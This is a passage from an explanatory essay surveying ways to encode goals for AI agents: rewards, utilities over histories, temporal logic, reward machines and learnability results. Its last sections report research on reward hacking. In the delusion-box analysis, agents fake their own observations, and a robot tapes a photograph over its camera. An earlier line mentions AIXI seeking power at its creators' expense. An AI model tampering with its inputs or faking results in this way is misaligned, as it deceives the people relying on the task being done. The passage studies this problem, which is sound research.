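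The main counterexample has two states and two actions, where a state describes the agent's current situation. The agent should act differently in the two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. For example, the household robot walks back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, putting out fresh flowers on each visit. Ann wants roses in one room and tulips in the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which. The robot's choice of flowers doesn't affect its route.

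Let action 1 be roses and action 2 be tulips, and let V(1,2) be the expected total reward for roses in the kitchen and tulips in the hall. A Markov reward pays a fixed amount for each combination of room and flower. If w₁ and w₂ are the numbers of visits to the kitchen and the hall, discounted if necessary, then

V(i, j) = w₁ · r(kitchen, i) + w₂ · r(hall, j)

The fixed route makes w₁ and w₂ the same for every policy. Adding up the two policies that Ann likes therefore gives the same four terms as adding up the two that she doesn't:

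V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)

So no choice of rewards can make both policies that Alice likes score higher than both of the others. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for roses in the kitchen and 1 for tulips in the hall, one acceptable policy gets the highest score, but the other gets 0, the lowest. If she gives the same reward for everything, all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues show that rewards still cannot express the task even if Alice can choose the discount factor or change how the agent moves between the states.

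Whether tulips are right for the hall depends on what is in the kitchen. According to Bowling and colleagues, this dependence violates the fifth axiom, because the step before the hall reverses the preference between the flowers. Similar cases arise easily. In a short account for the website of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is good depends on which way the robot was already going.

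Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. In it, the only acceptable policy takes a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches, and no reward can distinguish this policy from one that differs only in that state. Bowling and colleagues point out that the two policies produce identical histories, so neither can be preferred to the other under their definition of a goal.

To estimate how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The flower example is therefore not an isolated case, but people's goals are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results what share of ordinary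 goals would fail.

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes a task and an environment and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, to look for rewards that rank the policies correctly. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know where Bob will be working before she can specify her goal, which is a serious drawback in a universal encoding.

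### Adding memory, and what it costs

Alice can fix the flower problem by having the robot record which flowers it last put out and giving it 1 point whenever the new flowers are of the other kind. Both policies that Ann likes then earn a point on every visit after the first, and the other two earn nothing. The reward is still Markov because the record is part of the robot's current state. Subramani and colleagues also find that rewards with this kind of memory can express either-or tasks that plain Markov rewards cannot.

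The note doubles the number of states from two to four. Each further yes-or-no fact the robot must remember doubles the number again, so 20 such facts multiply it by about a million. Remembering its whole history would require far more states. A robot with 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions has 40 possible steps, so there are 40¹⁰, or about 10 quadrillion, possible ten-step histories. A robot that learned by trial and error would almost never encounter the same history twice, so it could learn little about any of them unless it found a way to generalise. This is one reason Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards.

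Most goals do not require a complete memory. The heating owner who wants something in between needs to know only whether the temperature has already left the range. Goals that involve risk may need a running total of rewards. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If its goal puts enough weight on a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it just received, so that the total is always 1. Silver and colleagues are right that rewards can represent an aversion to risk, but in cases like this the agent's state must also include what it has earned so far.

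In all these examples, someone has to decide in advance what the agent should remember, so much of the work of encoding the goal is designing the memory. Once the memory includes the note about flowers, defining the reward takes little extra work.

### Utilities over whole histories

A designer can also assign a utility to the whole history instead of a reward to each step. Any goal that meets the first four axioms has such a utility function, whether or not it meets the fifth. Ann's goal for the flowers is then easy to express as a utility of 1 for histories in which the two rooms have different flowers and 0 for the rest.

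The best-known theoretical agent that could pursue such goals is based on AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each environment ν an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Because it has unlimited computing power, it can help researchers separate whether someone can state a goal from whether an agent can compute how to achieve it.

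Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function *u* over histories. The best policy is then the one that maximises

Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · E[u(history) | ν, policy]

They are motivated partly by safety. They note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense in pursuit of reward, whatever rewards its creators chose, so it might be better to let users specify the utility function.

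Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, meaning roughly that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where *t* is the step at which it first takes a certain action. If it acts at step 2, it gets 0.5, and at step 100 it gets 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best even though the utility function ranks every history.

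Some everyday goals also fail the continuity condition. One is "the cat comes home eventually, however late", because the cat could still return after any finite number of days away. Adding a deadline makes the goal meet the condition.

Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations. If one interprets this as the agent's death, the designer has to assign utilities to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one can also interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and have the agent assume the worst.

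How an agent interprets the end of an interaction can change what it should do. In one example, an agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and receives that many points, weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second and so on. Each time it chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 point in total. Always choosing 2 is worth only ⅔ of a point if ending means death, with no more points. But if the agent treats the ending as a gap in its knowledge, the worst it can assume is 1 point per step from then on, and always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 points. The agent should therefore choose 1 under the first interpretation and 2 under the second, so a complete statement of its goal has to cover what happens if the interaction ends.

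### Utilities with no upper limit

Letting utility grow without limit, which seems natural for goals such as saving as much money as possible, can make expected utility meaningless. Suppose an agent thinks there is a ½ chance of a utility of 2, a ¼ chance of a utility of 4, a ⅛ chance of a utility of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

A theorem by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, implies that an agent like AIXI cannot avoid such strange beliefs. The agent in the theorem gives some probability to every computable environment, and its utility depends on what it perceives. Longer programs get lower probabilities, but these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable rate. The largest number that programs up to a given length can produce grows faster than any computable function of that length.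 Infinitely many environments therefore have utilities large enough to offset their low probabilities, and each adds at least 1 to the expected-utility sum.

If the utility function has no upper limit, and a computer can verify this, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no way to compare policies. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), similarly concluded that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The problem does not arise in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, because each lottery in it involves only finitely many histories.

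De Blanc describes several changes that would stop the theorem from applying, although expected utility might still be undefined. The agent could ignore some computable environments, have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or have a utility function that depends on something other than its perceptions. De Blanc thinks it is questionable anyway to assume that utility depends only on perceptions, like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves.

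The simplest solution is to put a limit on utility, but this changes the goal. For example, if an agent with *n* euros has a utility of n/(n + 1000), its utility can never reach 1. A million euros gives it 0.9990 and a billion gives it 0.999999. With a million euros, it would therefore refuse a chance to get a billion if there were a 1 in 500 risk of losing everything. Many people would make the same choice, so a bounded utility may be closer to what they want than "as much as possible" taken literally. But someone who values every extra euro equally, or every extra life saved, cannot use a bounded utility to express that goal to an agent like AIXI.

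### Does the encoding cover everything by saying nothing?

A common objection to utility functions over histories is that they are too flexible. For any policy without random choices, such as spinning on the spot whenever a bell rings, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy throughout and 0 to every other history. This makes the policy optimal. Silver and colleagues accept that a designer can similarly, in principle, encode any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. But if every possible agent maximises some utility function, we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximises one.

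Saying that a robot maximises some utility function does not explain its behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. This objection is weaker against using utility functions to encode goals, since a specific function, such as the probability that the box ends up in room B, rules out nearly every policy. A language that can express every goal can also express pointless ones, such as spinning when a bell rings, but that does not make it empty, any more than it makes English empty.

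The objection still matters when asking whether an agent really has a goal or only behaves in a way that could be described as having one. One reply comes from coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent without a utility function will waste resources. Suppose the robot will pay one cent to move the box from room A to room B, another to move it from B to C, and a third to move it from C back to A. After three moves, the box is back where it started, the robot has lost three cents, and it is willing to repeat the cycle. The transitivity axiom rules out such preferences. According to the argument, an agent that avoids this kind of loss must behave as though it had a utility function, and the claim that it has one is no longer empty because the robot with the box would be a counterexample.

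But the argument assumes that the robot cares only about its money and where the box is. If its utility can depend on the whole history, it may value moving the box in circles enough to pay three cents for it. Coherence arguments therefore need some independent restriction on what an agent can care about, because without one, any behaviour would count as coherent.

A better reply appeals to simplicity. The utility function for spinning when a bell rings has to contain the policy itself, so it is no shorter than a description of what the agent does. For a policy that responds differently to each of the 10 quadrillion ten-step histories, such a utility function would be enormous. The reward for getting the box into room B takes one line, yet it accounts for how the robot behaves when the door is shut, when the trolley is missing and in many other situations. On this view, an agent has a goal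 to the extent that a short utility function accounts for a lot of varied behaviour. An agent that never moves has a short utility function, but its policy is also short, so describing it as having a goal gains nothing.

The weakness of this reply is that a goal's length depends on the language used to describe it. "Ann is happy" takes three words in English, but a utility function over the robot's observations would have to list the smiles, tones of voice and remarks that indicate happiness, and the circumstances in which each is misleading. Judged by the length of that function, a robot devoted to Ann might seem to have a very long list of habits and no goal.

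## Goals as formulas or programs about the course of events

Some goals that are awkward or impossible to write as rewards take one line in a language designed to describe events. Ann's goal for the flowers, with roses in one room and tulips in the other, has no Markov reward. In temporal logic it is

[□(kitchen → roses) ∧ □(hall → tulips)] ∨ [□(kitchen → tulips) ∧ □(hall → roses)]

Here □ means "always", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula means that the kitchen always gets roses and the hall always gets tulips, or the other way round.

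The most widely used language of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL). Engineers first used it to specify how a computer system should behave, so they could verify that it did. Researchers adopted it in reinforcement learning because good reward functions are hard to design (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*). A formula combines basic terms that are true or false at each step, such as "the box is in room B", using "not" (¬), "and", "or" and four operators about time.

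| Operator | Name | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | Next | φ is true at the next step |
| ◇φ | Eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| □φ | Always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | Until | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that |

A history either satisfies a formula or doesn't. Since an agent usually can't be certain of success, Yang and colleagues have it maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. This is equivalent to assigning a utility of 1 to histories that satisfy the formula and 0 to the rest, so a formula is a compact way to write one kind of utility function.

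The best argument for writing goals as formulas is that people can read them and computers can reason about them. "Don't enter Ann's room until she has answered" becomes (¬enter) U answered, which states the order of events directly. Two goals can be joined with ∧. A program can also detect contradictions before anyone switches the robot on. Suppose one formula requires the hall door to stay shut, another requires the robot to take a parcel through that door, and a third encodes the fact that nothing can pass through a shut door. No history satisfies all three formulas. If the designer had written the rules as rewards and penalties, the robot would have broken whichever rule reduced its total reward the least.

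### One definition for several types of goal

Programmers of software agents used to treat goals to achieve, maintain, do or find out something as separate types, and many of their languages had no real goals. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues point out that what these languages called a goal was usually a sequence of actions (a "goal-to-do") rather than a description of the result (a "goal-to-be"). If a robot following the plan "pick up the box, carry it to room B, put it down" drops the box halfway, it can make another plan only if it also has a description of the result.

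van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, proposed a single definition. A goal is a mental attitude that represents preferred progressions of a multi-agent system, and the agent must have chosen to put effort into bringing them about. A progression is a sequence of states together with the steps between them, so the definition covers goals about results and goals about actions. The system includes the environment and any other agents, so one agent can have goals about what another believes. The condition about effort separates a goal from a mere wish, and from the specifications that engineers use to verify software.

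Each type of goal corresponds to a pattern in temporal logic. In these patterns, Bᵢφ means that agent *i* believes φ, and doneᵢ(a) means that agent *i* has just done action *a*.

| Type of goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Achieve φ | ◇φ |
| Maintain φ | □φ |
| Perform action *a* | ◇doneᵢ(a) |
| Query whether φ | ◇(Bᵢφ ∨ Bᵢ¬φ) |

The first four test goals fit these patterns with small changes:

1. The box ends up in room B: ◇□boxInB
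2. The room stays between 18 and 22 °C: □inRange
3. The robot finds out whether the door is locked: ◇(B_robot wasLocked ∨ B_robot ¬wasLocked)
4. Ann comes to know that the door is locked: ◇(locked ∧ B_Ann locked)

For goal 1, the achievement formula ◇boxInB is too weak because the robot could satisfy it by carrying the box through room B on the way to the cellar. The formula ◇□boxInB requires the box to stay in room B from some point on.

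The formula for goal 2 expresses the strict reading, on which one cold minute means the goal has failed. For agents that wait for something to go wrong and then fix it, van Riemsdijk and colleagues give the more lenient □(¬φ → ◇φ), meaning that whenever φ is false, it eventually becomes true again. A room that is in range for only one minute every winter, forever, would satisfy this formula, so an owner who wants the heating fixed within an hour has to include that time limit in the formula.

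In goal 3, "wasLocked" refers to the door's state when the robot received the goal. That formula does not require the robot's belief to be true, but the extra term "locked" in goal 4 requires Ann's belief to be true.

Writing out the operators also clarifies how goals combine. De Boer and colleagues note that an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema without having the goal of being in both at once, and they designed their language so that the third goal doesn't follow from the first two. In temporal logic, an agent can satisfy ◇home ∧ ◇cinema by going out and coming back, but it can't satisfy ◇(home ∧ cinema), which requires being in both places at the same time.

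Van Riemsdijk and colleagues accept that, in principle, any property that picks out a set of progressions could be a goal, but add that building an agent that can pursue every such goal may not be feasible. Their architecture handles a smaller range. An agent adopts a goal, activates it, makes plans for it and eventually drops it, according to conditions that it checks against its beliefs. An achievement goal has a success condition and a failure condition, and the agent keeps making new plans until it believes that one of them holds, then drops the goal. For maintenance goals, the agent only repairs problems after they happen, because preventing them would require it to predict the effects of its actions.

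### Goals with stages and deadlines

Many everyday goals mix these types. A digital assistant that books a meeting should get it into everyone's diary and then make sure that people stay available until it takes place. Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk, in *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, write this as an "achieve then maintain" goal:

◇(meetingScheduled ∧ (participantsAvailable U meetingOccurs))

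A second example is the goal that the assistant should not book travel until the budget has been approved, written (¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved. The operator U ("until") requires the budget to be approved eventually, so if the finance department never approves it, the assistant has failed even though it never booked anything. If the intention was only to forbid early booking, the formula should be [(¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved] ∨ □¬bookTravel. The English sentence could mean either, and an advantage of the notation is that whoever writes the goal has to choose one.

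Winikoff and colleagues also address conflicts between goals. They propose attaching to each goal a list of the resources it needs and the conditions that must hold before or during its pursuit. If Ann's nap requires quiet and the robot's vacuuming makes noise, the agent can compare the lists, find the conflict and suspend the vacuuming. In other cases, it could drop one of the goals or add a goal of restoring a condition that pursuing another goal broke.

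Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, show how an agent could pursue such goals without planning for arbitrary formulas. They translate several patterns into two basic goals, A(φ) for achieving φ and M(φ, τ) for maintaining φ until τ. The pattern ◇(τ ∧ (φ U τ′)) means that at some point τ is true and φ holds from then until τ′. An agent with this goal first checks whether it believes both τ and φ. If not, it suspends the goal and adopts A(φ ∧ τ). Once it believes both, it replaces the original goal with M(φ, τ′).

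An agent that follows these rules provably satisfies the original formula, provided that it always succeeds at its basic goals and, for a few patterns, that φ is true when the agent starts to maintain it. However, the proofs concern the sequence of the agent's beliefs, not events in the world. If the assistant wrongly believes that everyone is still available, it satisfies the formula in the sense of the proof even though half the people will miss the meeting.

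### Reward machines

Reinforcement learning programs learn from rewards, so using a structured goal with them requires turning it into rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) does this with a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by simple rules. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates the idea with the task of delivering mail to an office. For the household robot, the task could be to fetch the mail from the doormat and take it to Ann's study.

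| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail | Robot picks up the mail | 0 | Has mail |
| No mail | Anything else | 0 | No mail |
| Has mail | Robot drops the mail | 0 | No mail |
| Has mail | Robot reaches the study | 1 | Finished |
| Has mail | Anything else | 0 | Has mail |

At each step, the robot acts and its surroundings change. A procedure called the labelling function then lists the events that have occurred, such as "robot reaches the study". The machine uses this list and its current state to determine its next state, then supplies the reward. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) sets out the more general version, in which each machine state has its own reward function, so the same action can earn different amounts at different stages.

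Suppose the robot enters the study, goes to the doormat, picks up the mail and returns to the study. It gets no points for its first visit to the study and 1 point for its second. A reward that depended only on the robot's location would be the same for both visits.

The machine is a form of memory, like the note about the last flowers, and its two working states only double the number of situations the robot has to learn about. Toro Icarte and Klassen observe that programs usually treat the reward function as a black box, although a person has written its code and could show it to them. A robot with access to the machine can work out that its first visit to the study, which earned nothing, would have earned a point if it had been carrying the mail. It therefore learns something about the second stage while still in the first. In their experiments, using this structure reduced how much experience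 agents needed and improved their final policies.

Robotics researchers also write rewards in stages. *InterEvolve* (2026) uses reward programs for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. Each stage of a program has its own reward code and completion condition. A stage can last until its condition is met, require the robot to hold a position for some time, time out, or send the robot back to an earlier stage. Someone who wants the robot to push a box instead of lifting it can edit just one stage.

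A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but it has only finitely many states, so it can't express goals that require counting without an upper limit, such as "put back as many cups as you took out, however many that was". Even a goal it can express may need an enormous machine. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space at his local supermarket. For a car park with 100 spaces, a reward machine would need a state for every set of spaces already used, which is 2¹⁰⁰ states. A temporal formula needs only 100 terms, one "eventually" for each space, and an ordinary program needs only a list of spaces to tick off.

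### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Formulas combine easily, and *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows that rewards can be combined too, under certain restrictions. The tasks must share an environment and differ only in which endings earn the high reward and which earn the low one.

Suppose a robot must fetch one item, and each task gives a reward of 1 for a suitable item and 0 for any other. For tasks A and B, the reward for "A or B" is then the larger of the two tasks' rewards, the reward for "A and B" is the smaller, and the reward for "not A" is 1 minus the reward for A.

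| Item | Something blue | A cup | Blue and a cup | Blue and not a cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue book | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these definitions, tasks obey the ordinary laws of logic, such as "not not A" being the same as A. Each task is a set of acceptable items, and *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) describes the algebra using these sets. Four kinds of item give 16 possible sets, all of which can be built from "blue" and "cup". A robot that already knows how to reach each item can do any of the 16 tasks without further practice. Like the rat that collected all three pieces of cheese, the robot combines the goals before choosing what to do.

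The assumptions behind the algebra seem more serious than Abel and Ho suggest when they call them minor. They propose using it for goals such as running a marathon and not getting injured. But a runner can get injured at the halfway point and recover by the finish, so the algebra can express the second goal only if the final state contains a record of the injury. It also misrepresents "fetch a cup and fetch a book". No single item is both, so the combined task gives no reward, although a person would make two trips. The algebra works well for combining goals about final states, but goals that involve order or repetition require something like temporal logic or a reward machine.

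### Games that people invented, written as programs

The examples so far come from researchers, who naturally choose goals that suit their notation. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to make up goals. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture, and invented a single-player game with a scoring system. They described the setup, play and scoring in their own words, and could then try the game and revise it. Those who finished took about 44 minutes on average. The study produced 98 games, mostly involving throwing, stacking or tidying things.

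The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language based on PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Every program has a section on what the player should do and a section on how to score it, and may also specify how to arrange the room and when the game ends. A game of throwing balls into a bin looks roughly like this in simplified form:

- Play: once (player holds ball), then while (ball is moving and player is not holding it), then once (ball is still and in the bin)
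- Score: the number of times this happens

An interpreter scores a game by turning the program into a state machine, much like a reward machine, and running it over a recording of someone playing. The program can therefore count partial successes, whereas a formula is either true or false.

The programs shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, treating "holds a ball" and "holds a block" as the same structure. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. This is what one would expect if people build new goals mainly from familiar pieces and occasionally add a new one. Participants also relied on common sense about objects, in that several threw blocks but nobody tried to stack balls.

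The researchers then built a model that generates new games. Each program's fitness is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as its length, whether it contains redundant conditions and how well its parts fit together. To find the weights, the researchers made damaged copies of the human games by replacing random pieces of code, then adjusted the weights so that the originals scored higher. The model searches for new games by making random changes to existing ones. It sorts games into compartments by type and keeps a new game only if its compartment is empty or the game already there has a lower fitness. This prevents the search from filling up with variants of one good game.

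To test the results, 100 new participants rated games on five-point scales without knowing where the games came from. Some were human games, some were "matched" model games from compartments that also contained a human game, and some were "unmatched" model games from compartments without one.

| Quality | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0.00 | 1.04* |
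| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that people could not tell the matched games from the human ones is a little strong. The difference of 0.20 in human-likeness has a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with a real difference of about 0.7 points, and raters often disagreed with one another. The unmatched games were clearly worse. Some combined parts that made sense individually but not together, such as throwing a golf ball and arranging blocks.

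The ratings are evidence more about the model that generates games than about whether programs can represent any goal. The translation of the 98 games is better evidence on that question, but it also has limits. The researchers extended their language whenever a game didn't fit, which shows that such a language can be expanded but not that any fixed version is complete. They also left out six games that were unclear or under-specified and two that were too complex. Participants had to use only the objects in the room and could not involve other players, so the study tested few goals like "make Ann happy" or "spoil Ann's game".

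### What an agent can learn from finite experience

A formula can be easy to write but hard for an agent to act on. Yang and colleagues ask which LTL goals an agent can reliably learn to pursue in an unfamiliar environment. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" learning, which requires that, after a limited amount of practice, the agent has at least a 1 − δ chance of finding a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. The amount of practice may depend on δ, ε, the goal and the size of the environment, but not on probabilities the agent cannot know in advance.

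They prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that whether the agent has succeeded is always settled within a fixed number of steps. For example, "the light is on for the next two steps" is finitary, but "the door eventually opens" isn't, because however long the door has stayed shut, it might still open.

Their proof uses two environments that are nearly impossible to tell apart. Imagine a door with two unlabelled switches. Each time the robot presses the first, there is a small probability *p* that the door opens for good. Each time it presses the second, there is the same probability that the door jams for good. Usually nothing happens. In another house, the switches are the other way round. The robot may practise as much as it likes and reset the door afterwards, and its goal is ◇open. The right switch is certain to work eventually and the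 wrong one never will, so a mistake is as costly as it could be. But until the robot has seen the door open or jam, it can only guess. To meet the standard, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

practice steps. With δ = 0.1, that is 16 steps if *p* is one in ten, 1,609 if *p* is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know *p*, no amount of practice is guaranteed to be enough. The same argument applies to "the door never jams", and Yang and colleagues extend it to every LTL formula that isn't finitary. When they ran several existing learning algorithms on environments like this one, the amount of practice required did climb steeply as *p* fell.

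A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses and *p* is one in a million, using all of them on the right switch has only about a 0.01% chance of working, so choosing the wrong switch barely lowers the chance of success. If *p* is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will soon see the effect.

None of the formulas for test goals 1 to 4 is finitary, but all four become finitary with a time limit, such as "the box is in room B at six o'clock". For household tasks, this is probably closer to what people mean. The formulas can get long, since "the room is in range for 100 steps" needs 100 terms in plain LTL, but researchers have designed more concise languages for such goals. The result matters more for goals like "the reactor never overheats", because a tiny hourly probability of overheating adds up over decades, and a deadline would make the goal weaker than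 what people want.

There are other ways around the problem. The agent's designer may know a minimum value for *p*, which limits how much practice the agent needs. An algorithm can also report how good its policy is guaranteed to be, although in the worst case it can guarantee nothing. Or the designer can replace the goal with a similar one in which later events count for less, so that "eventually" becomes "preferably soon", as with discounted rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that this last approach works for any objective that a computer can calculate to any desired precision. To calculate a value in finite time, the computer must stop reading the history at some point, so everything after that point can make only a small difference. The agent can then treat the goal almost as if it had a deadline.

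The theorem therefore limits what an agent can be sure of learning, not what LTL can express. An agent that already knows how its environment works is unaffected. The problem is not specific to logic, since Yang and colleagues note a similar lack of guarantees for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) says that earlier algorithms with proofs of optimality need too much data and depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose, and develops one that learns from less experience. This is compatible with the theorem, because an algorithm can converge on the best policy without any limit on how long that takes.

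### Deciding when "happy" is true

Every method in this section relies on something outside the formula or program to decide when its basic terms are true. In LTL and reward machines, a labelling function does this. The logic determines what follows from the labels but cannot correct them.

For test goal 5, a designer could write □happy, meaning that Ann should be happy from now on, or ◇□happy, meaning that she should be happy from some later time on. Choosing a formula is useful because it settles a question the English left open. But "happy" is only a label. If the labelling function returns "true" whenever Ann smiles, the goal is to keep her smiling. Goal 6 can be written just as simply, as □¬annSucceeds, but the labelling function would have to determine what Ann is trying to do before it could determine whether she had done it.

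Davidson and colleagues had an easier task because their bedroom was a simulation, and software can look up whether a ball is in a bin. Even so, their interpreter left out a few rarely used terms that were too complicated to implement, and they designed it to miss some real successes rather than count false ones. They say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest representing such a goal as a probability distribution over several programs, perhaps one about grades and another about effort. This would capture uncertainty about what the person means, but each program would still need its own basic terms.

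Small errors in labelling can also have large effects, because "always" and "eventually" apply to every step. Suppose a sensor misjudges the temperature in one minute out of every thousand, at random. Over the 1,440 minutes of a day, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 76%. The robot would usually conclude that it had failed at □inRange even if the room was in range all day. A detector of happiness with the same error rate would usually report success at ◇happy even if Ann was miserable all day. A capable agent might cause worse problems than these random errors by looking for situations in which the detector is wrong, as with the apricot and the reward button.

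An average over the day would be much less sensitive to a few random errors, so a designer with an unreliable detector may prefer a reward to a strict formula. But averaging doesn't help if the detector is consistently wrong about someone who hides her feelings. Yang and colleagues define the labelling function on the complete state of the environment, so to use the term "happy" they would need a state description that already specifies whether Ann is happy. The robot would have to build that description itself, using only its cameras and microphones.

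## Goals as statements about the agent's model of the physical world

A robot can't directly observe a box any more than it can happiness, because it receives only an image from its camera. If the designer writes test goal 1 as "the image shows the box in room B", the robot can achieve it by showing the camera a photograph, much as the agent in the apricot example could get its reward without supplying an apricot.

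The hard part of encoding a goal is probably specifying what it refers to. Suppose two robots have the same formula, ◇□boxInB, but "boxInB" refers to the box for one robot and to the camera image for the other. The robots then have different goals, and rewriting the formula as a reward or a program would not make the second robot's goal refer to the box.

This hardly matters for simple machines. A robot that can only push things will change the image by moving the box, so both goals lead to the same behaviour. The goals can lead to different behaviour when the robot has other ways to change the image.

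### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem by imagining a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent acts and gives the delusion box a small program *d*. If the surroundings produce the observation *o*, the agent receives *d(o)*. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always produces the same picture. The delusion box stands for any way an agent might alter its own input, such as holding a photograph in front of its camera.

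Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all variants of AIXI, would use it.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Yes |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, preferably soon | Yes |
| Prediction-seeker | How often it predicts its next observation | Yes |
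| Knowledge-seeker | How much it learns about its surroundings | Not consistently |

The argument about the reinforcement learner is a short calculation. Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to there being a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward per step that it expects if it doesn't use one. The maximum reward is 1. Using the delusion box is worth at least *P*, because the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in every world without a delusion box. Using it is therefore better once

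P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that could earn an average of 0.9 honestly will cheat once it is more than 91% sure that the delusion box exists. The goal-seeker will cheat at a lower probability, because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and faking the result takes one, it will cheat once the probability is above 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%.

The prediction-seeker gives itself a picture that never changes because such a picture is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker has an incentive to avoid this, since it learns nothing from a picture it chose itself.

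Ring and Orseau describe these results as arguments rather than full proofs. The case against the first two agents is still convincing, because the designer defined success by what the agent observes, and the delusion box is the easiest way to produce those observations. The knowledge-seeker is little help to someone who needs a box moved, because its only goal is to learn.

### Scoring the inferred state

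People often care about things they are not observing. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness, which he judges from his mental model of the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't confuse him about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

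Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should also work in two steps. First, it uses its history *h* of actions and observations to find a model *q* of its surroundings, preferring models that are short and make the history likely. The model includes hidden variables, such as the position of a box. Second, the agent applies its utility function to those variables. Since it is usually unsure of their values, it averages over each possible sequence of hidden states *z*:

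u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

For test goal 1, suppose the robot's camera shows the correct room 95% of the time. As before, a push moves the box into room B with probability 0.8, the trolley always works, and the robot has two steps. It can also tape a photograph of the box in room B over its lens.

| Plan | Chance that the final image shows the box in room B | Chance that the box is in room B |
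|---|---|---|
| Push at both steps | 91.4% | 96% |
| Fetch the trolley, then wheel the box | 95% | 100% |
| Tape the photograph over the lens | 100% | 0% |

A robot that scores the camera image chooses to tape a photograph to the lens. If it instead scores the box's inferred position, it chooses to move the box with the trolley, because its model predicts that the photograph would leave the box where it is.

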